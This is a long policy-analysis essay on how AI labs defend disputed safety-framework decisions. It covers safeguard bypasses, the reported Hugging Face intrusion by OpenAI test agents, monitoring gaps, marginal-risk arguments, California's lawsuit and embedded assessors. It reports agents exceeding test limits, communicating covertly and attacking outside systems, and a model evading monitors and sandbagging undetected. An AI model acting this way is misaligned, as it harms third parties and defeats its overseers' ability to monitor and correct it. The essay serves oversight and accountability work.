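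Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. A source close to the government's thinking criticized Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. These views are compatible, because the bypass could have been minor and Anthropic could still have been slow to respond to it.

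Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. The company says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The upgrade shows that the earlier safeguard had a gap, but it isn't an admission that the safeguard was inadequate. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the new classifier doesn't remove the model's ability to find the vulnerabilities, which is true of any safeguard that works by blocking requests.

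Anthropic's claim that the Amazon bypass was narrow has held up so far, but the evidence for it is limited. Moussouris supports the claim, but Anthropic chose to show her the report, and the center's opinion comes from Anthropic's own post. Getting past a cyber classifier also wouldn't show that the ASL-3 deployment measures had failed, because those measures, as Anthropic described them in 2025, cover only CBRN weapons.

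### OpenAI's production safeguards

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI wrote that its production safeguards, the ones on the products it sells, "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident". It based this claim on retrospective testing, most of which it had described in its technical report a week earlier.

| Production safeguard | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests | They would have flagged the high-risk outputs as unsafe |
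| The instructions and software used in Codex | Attempts to compromise surrounding systems could fall below 1% of their usual rate |
| Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |

None of these was running in the July tests. OpenAI's claim also became stronger between the two documents. In August it had said that the safeguards would have *detected* the incident as unsafe. This matters because detection helps only if something then stops the model, and staff had let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert. Auto-review can block an action, but it can also ask the user to confirm it, and the agents did not each have a user on hand to answer.

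The reduction in attempts is less reassuring when there are many agents. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 50% chance of attacking nearby systems, and that production instructions cut this to 0.5%. On average, six agents would still attack. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is only about 0.2%. In July the agents passed their discoveries on to each other, so a few successes could have helped many other agents. The classifiers might well have stopped those six, but a hundredfold reduction in each agent's chance of attacking would not have been enough by itself.

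OpenAI's claim is untested. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on six days at OpenAI's premises, but the investigators went there to understand the agents' behavior, not to rerun OpenAI's safeguard tests.

### Why protecting customers doesn't answer a duty about internal use

OpenAI says the products its customers use are safer than the models in the test. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI lacked safeguards inside the company, which depends on what was running there in July.

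Some of the production safeguards also address the wrong risk. The cyber classifiers guard against misuse, but nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's framework handles unrequested attacks through misalignment safeguards, which concern the company's own use of its models. A filter on ChatGPT doesn't restrain a model working in a research cluster with access to the company's own systems.

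OpenAI had a good reason to switch off its classifiers, since it was testing the limits of the models' abilities, but it could have left other safeguards on. In a later evaluation of Sol and Astra, it ran its safeguards in "observation-only mode", which records what a model does without interfering. If it had done the same in July, it could have measured the models' full ability and still had a warning that they were attacking real systems.

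OpenAI did monitor some of its internal work. On August 18, it said it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal deployments of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It conceded that the monitors "were not applied to all inference and training runs using tools" (inference means running a trained model). In the technical report, it said that its newer monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is a point in the new system's favor, but it also confirms that the safeguard best suited to the danger was not in place where OpenAI needed it.

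The gap began before the July tests. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure and serious unauthorized communication between agents had both increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Passing on such observations is part of any safeguard that depends on people, but the leaders who handled the July 5 security incident didn't know how significant the message board was.

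OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that two outside testers had reported incidents in which models went beyond the limits of their tests. It noted that some such evaluations deliberately use lowered safeguards. The models in those tests, too, may therefore have lacked the standard protections of a public product.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its framework, because it is unclear whether the July tests counted as large-scale internal use and whether the research model was Critical. But if the framework required misalignment safeguards for those tests, OpenAI can't meet that requirement by citing the safeguards on its products.

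### Safeguards that travel with the model

A filter protects only the places where a company installs it, but training a model to respect limits can, if the training works, protect every place where the company runs the model, including a research cluster. OpenAI tried to measure whether the training worked with "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to misbehave in a simulated setting.

In the ExploitGym simulations, Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time when run without production safeguards. Astra never did, though it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

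Sol's 56% result shows how little OpenAI could rely on the model's own restraint once it had switched off the other safeguards. That left isolation and monitoring for protection, and in July the isolation failed and the monitoring didn't cover everything. The test simulated the benchmark, where the model is told to develop exploits, so the 56% is not an estimate of how often Sol misbehaves for ordinary customers.

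Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many tests it ran. If a model makes no attempts in 100 independent tests, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. OpenAI also designed the tests after the intrusion and had put particular effort into making Astra respect security restrictions. Astra might do worse in situations that neither its training nor the tests covered.

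OpenAI used other safeguards besides training. On August 7, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, OpenAI said it was monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and pausing internal work that didn't yet meet its stricter security rules. By August 18 it also required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as Sol. If a monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

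These measures are a much better answer to a complaint about Astra than the production safeguards are to one about July, because they are the right kind of safeguard and they cover internal work. When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it extended misalignment monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools.

It is less certain whether the monitoring works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security rules, so the company is relying more on the model's good behavior as its reasoning becomes harder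 to monitor.

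## Does it matter that comparable models were already public?

When Amazon's researchers got Claude Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities, Anthropic replied in part that weaker public models could find them too. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere, and anyone with the Amazon report could check by giving the other models the same requests. Anthropic's argument covered a handful of outputs, and a developer that makes the same argument about a whole model has much more to prove.

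### Risk with the release, minus risk without it

The defense depends on marginal risk, which is the difference between two quantities:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it doesn't.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack next year is 5% if a company withholds its model and 5.1% if the company releases it. Both figures include the danger from everything else people can already use. The marginal risk is the difference between them, 0.1 percentage points. It would also be 0.1 points if the figures were 50% and 50.1%, so a developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk even when the overall risk is very high.

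To show that a release adds almost no risk, a developer has to name an existing model that is equally capable at the dangerous task, has equally weak safeguards, and is available to the same people. For example, a criminal who wants exploits gets little help from a model that refuses to write them, and can't use one reserved for vetted security companies.

Small differences in ability can also matter. Suppose 1,000 people would attempt an attack, and 10% would succeed with a new model, compared with 8% using the best model already public. Many people would call the two models comparable, but releasing the new one would lead to 100 successful attacks instead of 80.

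After California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, the company said that every major lab faces the same problem. This is different from arguing that comparable models were already public, because a weakness shared by all labs doesn't give attackers a public substitute for any lab's model.

### Models that can't be recalled

It also matters whether the existing model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. A developer that hosts a model on its own machines can withdraw it, add a filter or ban a user, but it can't do any of this to copies that people have downloaded. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after launching it. If a rival had released a model the day after that launch because Fable 5 was already public, that justification would no longer have applied two days later.

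| New release | Existing model has open weights | Existing model is hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Good support for the defense, since attackers will keep the open model anyway | Some support, if safeguards and access are similar |
| Open weights | Some support, if the new model is no easier to adapt for harm | Little support, since only the existing model can be restricted later |

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

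In April 2025, OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It sets itself these conditions:

1. It must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has happened.
2. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
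3. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
4. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information that supports this claim.

The clause affects only the safeguards and leaves the model's rating alone.

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause in public. It defended GPT-5.3-Codex by interpreting the framework's wording. When it designated Astra as Critical, it argued that the model's safeguards made it safe enough to release, and did not cite what rivals had done. Under the third condition, the original requirement applies unless OpenAI has announced an adjustment, so it can't use the clause to excuse a gap that a critic discovers later.

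The conditions are also easier to meet than they look when the rival has no safeguards. Almost any filter is more protective than none, and relaxing the rules for a second model may not raise the overall risk much if attackers already have an unguarded one. OpenAI could fairly answer that strict safeguards would then burden its legitimate users while stopping few attackers.

A less conspicuous provision may matter more. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. OpenAI doesn't commit to announcing when this factor is used, or to keeping its safeguards stronger than a competitor's. The group could therefore accept a weaker safeguard because of a competitor's release without anyone formally invoking the clause. Outsiders would find out only if OpenAI published the group's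 reasoning.

Both provisions may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gave competitors' actions a much larger role in its policy when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, adds that earlier versions of the policy also warned that the company might drop key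 commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

Version 3.1, from April 2026, sets rules for using a marginal-risk argument. They apply if Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Anthropic must then publish a comparison with competitors' capabilities and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve it along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

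Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk. This deals with the problem of the 5% and 50% worlds, because readers learn which world the company thinks they are in.

An appendix to the policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors, and all of them are reasons for more caution.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
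|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release if necessary |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

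"Highly capable" here means able to automate AI research to the degree described in Anthropic's threshold, so the first two commitments don't apply to a model that is dangerous only in biology or hacking. They also don't cover the situation Anthropic rewrote the policy to address, in which strong competitors are close behind and some are careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

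Version 3.4 of the policy has been in force since July 8, 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists five kinds of change to the policy since the previous report, and none of them is about competitors.

Google DeepMind's provision is vaguer than OpenAI's four conditions or Anthropic's approval rules, so critics have less to hold the company to. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did something similar.

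### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI made a detailed marginal-risk argument in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Before the release, OpenAI researchers used the company's best training methods to try to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed the attacker was technically skilled and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

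They first gave the model further reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while it worked on specialist problems, including finding errors that OpenAI's o3 had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

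The team compared the results with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with o3, which was hosted.

| Tests | Compared with | How the fine-tuned gpt-oss did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | o3 | One point better on one test, worse on the others |
| OpenAI's biology tests | The three open models | Best overall, though often by little |
| Biology tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | o3 | About the same on average |
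| SecureBio's biology tests | DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing | About 3 to 5 points better |
| Cybersecurity tests | o3 | No better on any test |

Extra training barely helped with hacking. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose an attacker on a live system.

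Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already public, but would not significantly advance the frontier. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group found that even the fine-tuned model was below High in both areas. If so, OpenAI didn't need to argue that comparable models were already public, because the safeguards for High models didn't apply.

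The comparison was uneven because the team did not fine-tune the three rival models. This probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, so a fairer comparison would probably strengthen OpenAI's conclusion. But OpenAI's finding that another open model scored "at or near" gpt-oss on most biology tests came from comparing the models as released, with gpt-oss not using the web. A serious attacker would care about how dangerous each model becomes after fine-tuning, and the study doesn't show which would be more dangerous.

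The finding that gpt-oss was below High has a different weakness. It relied partly on a comparison with o3, which generally did better and was itself rated below High. OpenAI based that rating on its own evaluations, and the two models scored about the same on SecureBio's tests. If OpenAI rated o3 too low in biology, it may have made the same mistake with gpt-oss. The claim that gpt-oss added little doesn't depend on o3's rating, and SecureBio's tests partly support it, since the fine-tuned model beat DeepSeek's by only a few points.

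Open models have since improved, and by late 2026 the best were only some months behind the leading closed models and well ahead of o3, which dates from April 2025. Anyone looking for a dangerous open model now has better options than gpt-oss, so its continued availability matters less than it did. The original decision to release it still has to be judged against what people could download in August 2025. But because open models have improved, a developer could now release something far more dangerous than gpt-oss and still truthfully report a small marginal risk.

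### How small steps add up

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could gradually push the frontier to High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements", and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose every developer follows a rule that a new model may exceed the best public model by up to 8% on some scale of dangerous ability. If the best public model starts at 100, the first release can reach 108. The sixth can reach

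100 × 1.08⁶ ≈ 159,

which is 59% above the starting point. After nine releases the level has doubled. If the dangerous threshold is at 150, the sixth release crosses it, even though its developer can truthfully say that the model is only slightly better than one already available. The six models could come from six companies, none of which meant to raise the level by more than 8%.

A developer might reply that a competitor would have released a comparable model within weeks anyway, so its own release only brought the danger forward a little. That could well be true in a particular case. But if the competitor reasons the same way, each company is using the others' expected releases to justify its own, and a release that seemed inevitable might not have happened if they had all held back.

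A fixed baseline solves part of the problem. OpenAI's High threshold in biology and Google DeepMind's CCLs both have one, so the sixth model would still count as having crossed the threshold. That leaves open whether its developer must apply the full safeguards. The test in OpenAI's clause is whether *an* adjustment meaningfully increases the overall risk, so six adjustments that each add a little risk could all pass and together add a lot. OpenAI could close this gap by judging each new adjustment together with all the earlier ones.

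### Two nearly equal scores

In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored nearly the same on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI's figures were 73.5% for Sol and 74.2% for Mythos Preview, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI could have argued from these scores that releasing Sol would add no risk.

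That argument would have failed because few people could use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organizations. OpenAI initially limited Sol to about 20 organizations approved by the US government, but it planned a wider release within weeks. For a criminal who could never get access to Mythos Preview, the right comparison was between Sol and the best model they could otherwise use. Sol did add little for a security company that already had Mythos Preview.

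Sol's safeguards also make the comparison harder. OpenAI scans every conversation with Sol for signs of biological, chemical or cyber attacks. A second classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another model checks it. Vetted organizations can get versions with fewer restrictions. An ordinary customer would therefore get less help with exploits than Sol's score of 73.5% suggests, which is a reason to think its wider release was safer than the benchmark alone implies. But this argument depends on Sol's safeguards, not on whether Mythos Preview existed.

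The two models may not have been equally capable. Sol used only about a third as many output tokens as Mythos Preview. *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, an opinion piece in a Substack newsletter, points out that Sol's score was still climbing as it used more tokens, whereas GPT-5.5's had begun to level off soon after 100,000. With a larger budget, Sol might have overtaken Mythos Preview. The piece speculates that a company could choose a token budget that keeps its model just below a level that would alarm the government, but it admits that other explanations are possible and offers no evidence that OpenAI did this. Still, anyone using a tie to defend a release should report how the scores change with more computation.

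By September the benchmark could no longer separate the strongest models. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was concerned that it might have seen the test material during training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently, and Astra again did much better than Sol. Contamination can hide a real gap between models as well as create a false one, so equal scores on an old public benchmark are not good evidence that two models are equally dangerous.

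### Does withholding a model protect anyone?

If attackers can already download a nearly equal model, withholding a new one protects few people. It also denies security teams abilities they could use to find and fix flaws. A safeguard that inconveniences defenders while attackers use another model could make things worse.

Attackers use cheap open models. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It also thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

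This is decent evidence that open models are good enough for routine attacks, so withholding a stronger model would not have stopped many of them. It is much weaker evidence about the attacks that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. A model rated Critical under OpenAI's framework can break into well-defended systems in new ways, and an open model that helps with familiar attacks is not a substitute for one.

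The trade in resold access also suggests that hosted models offer attackers something open models don't. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse of AI models over the previous few months, some of it involving credentials stolen from business customers. If open models were just as useful, attackers would have less reason to steal access to closed ones, though they might still do so to get free computing or hide behind someone else's identity.

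Restricting a model can help even if it only delays wider access to its abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses before the same offensive abilities become widely available. If open models are some months behind the best closed ones, restricting a new closed model can give defenders those months. This argument undermines the comparable-models defense for the newest models, which are the least likely to have an open equivalent and the most likely to cross a threshold.

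Anthropic has recently held back models despite its worries about acting alone. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The decision fits its February argument about competitors, since a company can delay general release without stopping development. It also shows that a developer with strong rivals doesn't have to treat their releases as a reason to release its own models.

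## Who can check whether a developer's rebuttal is right?

Outsiders can't check most of these rebuttals, because the company accused of breaking its framework also decides whether it did. Executives decide at OpenAI and Anthropic, and internal bodies decide at Google DeepMind.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote the ambiguous rule, explained what it meant, chose the proxy tests for autonomy and judged the results. It may have been right each time, but its critics could not see the full results and could appeal only to the state of California.

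### OpenAI's board committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that oversees the company's decisions, has some independence from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, explains that it belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and has a duty only to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. The committee can require safety measures or halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured these terms in 2025, when they allowed OpenAI to restructure.

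The committee has used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. But the public doesn't know which models these were or whether a threshold was in dispute.

In September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit board member who did not also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Part-time directors without staff have to get most of their evidence from the company, which makes it hard for them to catch a mistake in its rebuttal.

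### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that breaks a promise in its framework may also be breaking the law. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, as Nolan explains, and penalties could reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious the violation is and how long it lasts. The attorney general enforces the law.

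The ban on misleading statements could apply to developers' rebuttals. A developer that answers a critic by saying it complied is making a public statement about compliance, so a misleading answer might break the law even if the release did not.

The Midas Project's complaint in February 2026 was an early chance to see how the law works. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation as something "some have claimed", which suggests that no official finding was public by then.

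A similar complaint would now be harder to make. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second, narrower framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as the one SB 53 requires. The new framework's second and third tiers of cyber risk closely match the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical, but the duties attached to them are much looser.

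The new document commits OpenAI to "appropriate" measures that reduce risk to an acceptable level, instead of listing required safeguards for each threshold. It doesn't assign misalignment safeguards to any cyber tier. A critic could no longer point to a missing safeguard and say that the text required it. It also drops the promise to halt development of a Critical model, and it applies in fewer cases to models used only inside OpenAI.

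Not For Private Gain calls the new framework "watered-down", which is fair as far as these duties go. OpenAI says it will keep using the older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law, and that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". A critic might argue that this description is misleading if OpenAI breaks the Preparedness Framework, but that argument is less direct than the one the Midas Project made in February.

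### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it tested its models, and that its testing endangered other people's computer systems. He could prove both points without showing that any model was High or Critical.

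| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Established, since OpenAI has confirmed it |
| OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning did not run on the tests involved | Established, since OpenAI has acknowledged it |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | Alleged; California says OpenAI admitted this to the attorney general's office |
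| OpenAI broke its own internal policies | Alleged |
| OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate and misled the public | Alleged |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | Alleged; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |

The figure of 80 loss-of-control incidents could be strong evidence because California attributes it to OpenAI. But its importance depends on what OpenAI counted, which could include both an agent opening a file it shouldn't and an agent breaking into another company. California also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents.

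OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. It added that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta models have also got into other organizations' systems without permission. But neither other companies' failures nor the improvements OpenAI made after July show that it followed its own policies. The statement quoted by Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, doesn't address the figure of 80 or the alleged breach of internal policies.

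California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender the profits from them, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. They could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI misled.

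The documents in the case may matter more than the money to anyone trying to check OpenAI's rebuttals. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. A court can order a company to hand over more, including records of what its staff knew and when. But the judge may keep sensitive documents sealed, and the case could settle before much becomes public.

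### Assessors inside the companies

Some outside assessors now work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this. Outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. The danger also depends on company procedures, such as whether monitors cover every use of a model, and testers can't learn about these procedures from the model alone.

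In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Instead, it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

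OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how much AI speeds up its research | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
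| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

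OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six-week pilot is not comparable to such access. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can refuse requests for more information, though Transluce will publicly report its requests and which ones OpenAI declined.

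The ban on publishing about internal-only models is a serious restriction. The research model that did most of the hacking in July was never on sale. If Transluce tested that model and found it to be Critical, Transluce could tell the board's Safety and Security Committee but not the public.

OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it's unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This sensibly guards against repeating an employee's mistake, but it could also keep an embarrassing fact out of a report. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

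### What METR found at Anthropic

Even before METR moved into Anthropic's offices, it had access to the company's evidence for its reviews. One review, published in May 2026, shows that a developer can be right about a model even when its published argument is poor (METR, 2026). It examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

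A later review came much closer to checking a threshold claim. Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets one of its thresholds for AI research at the point where AI makes its models improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the work. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

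METR saw the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This shows that Anthropic's public statement left out how close the judgment was, which an outsider could not have known, though it doesn't show that the statement was false.

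Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She relied on METR's published finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in the year to October 2026. That period runs past July, so she could be right about October without contradicting Anthropic's statement about its July models. In an early November filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

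Readers still can't check METR's judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose this and describe much of what was missing. Redactions had mattered less in the spring, when METR (2026) reviewed five redacted passages in another Anthropic report and thought publishing them would add little to public understanding.

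OpenAI has also asked METR to leave out information that bears on OpenAI's thresholds. METR had recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for these thresholds when it released gpt-oss. METR's (2025) account of OpenAI's response originally mentioned differences between the published study and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because it considers drafts confidential. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost a way to see how OpenAI's explanation had changed.

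### Which defenses could assessors test?

Embedded assessors could help most in checking the safeguards defense. With access to system logs, they could establish whether a filter or monitor was running on a given date and which systems it covered. They could also try to bypass it. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors. But assessors who arrive in December can test only the safeguards running then, so they need old records to judge what was in place in July.

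Assessors could check the elicitation defense by rerunning a model with better tools or more computation, if the company has kept the model and gives them enough computing time. To check the test-measure defense, they would also need to know what result the company counts as crossing the threshold. METR knew this for Anthropic's research threshold because Anthropic had stated a number.

The assessments announced at OpenAI mostly concern alignment and monitoring, not whether a model is High or Critical in biology or cybersecurity, so they are unlikely to settle the disputes over o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The pilot study that Google joined earlier in 2026, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, is similarly limited as a check on Google DeepMind's judgments about its CCLs. METR's report on the pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covers the risk from misaligned agents inside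 those companies, not whether Gemini models could help outsiders with cyberattacks or weapons.

Inside access helps much less when a developer's defense rests on the wording of its safety framework, because critics can already read the framework. An assessor might find an email showing that, before the release, staff read the rule the way the developer does now. That would make the developer's explanation more believable, but it wouldn't make the reading correct. Someone with authority to interpret the text, such as a judge, would have to decide that.

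Anyone can test part of the comparable-models defense by giving the same tasks to two public models. An assessor inside one company can also test a version of that company's model with fewer restrictions, but would usually need a rival's cooperation to compare it fairly with the rival's hosted model.

### The records an outsider would need

An outsider could judge most of these rebuttals with four records. A developer could leave dangerous or commercially sensitive details out of the public versions and show those details to an assessor instead.

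Checking a rebuttal requires knowing which framework was in force on the release date. Developers revise their frameworks often, and Google cleared Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after rewording the relevant threshold. OpenAI promises to publish an explanation of any material change to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days of making it, so it could release a model under a new rule before the public knows what has changed. Publishing each change before it takes effect would prevent this.

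The record of a threshold decision should include the date, the people who decided, their reasons, the evidence they used and any serious disagreement among them. It should also state which result would have led them to the opposite conclusion. OpenAI could then show how it classified the research model from the July intrusion, or admit that it never classified it.

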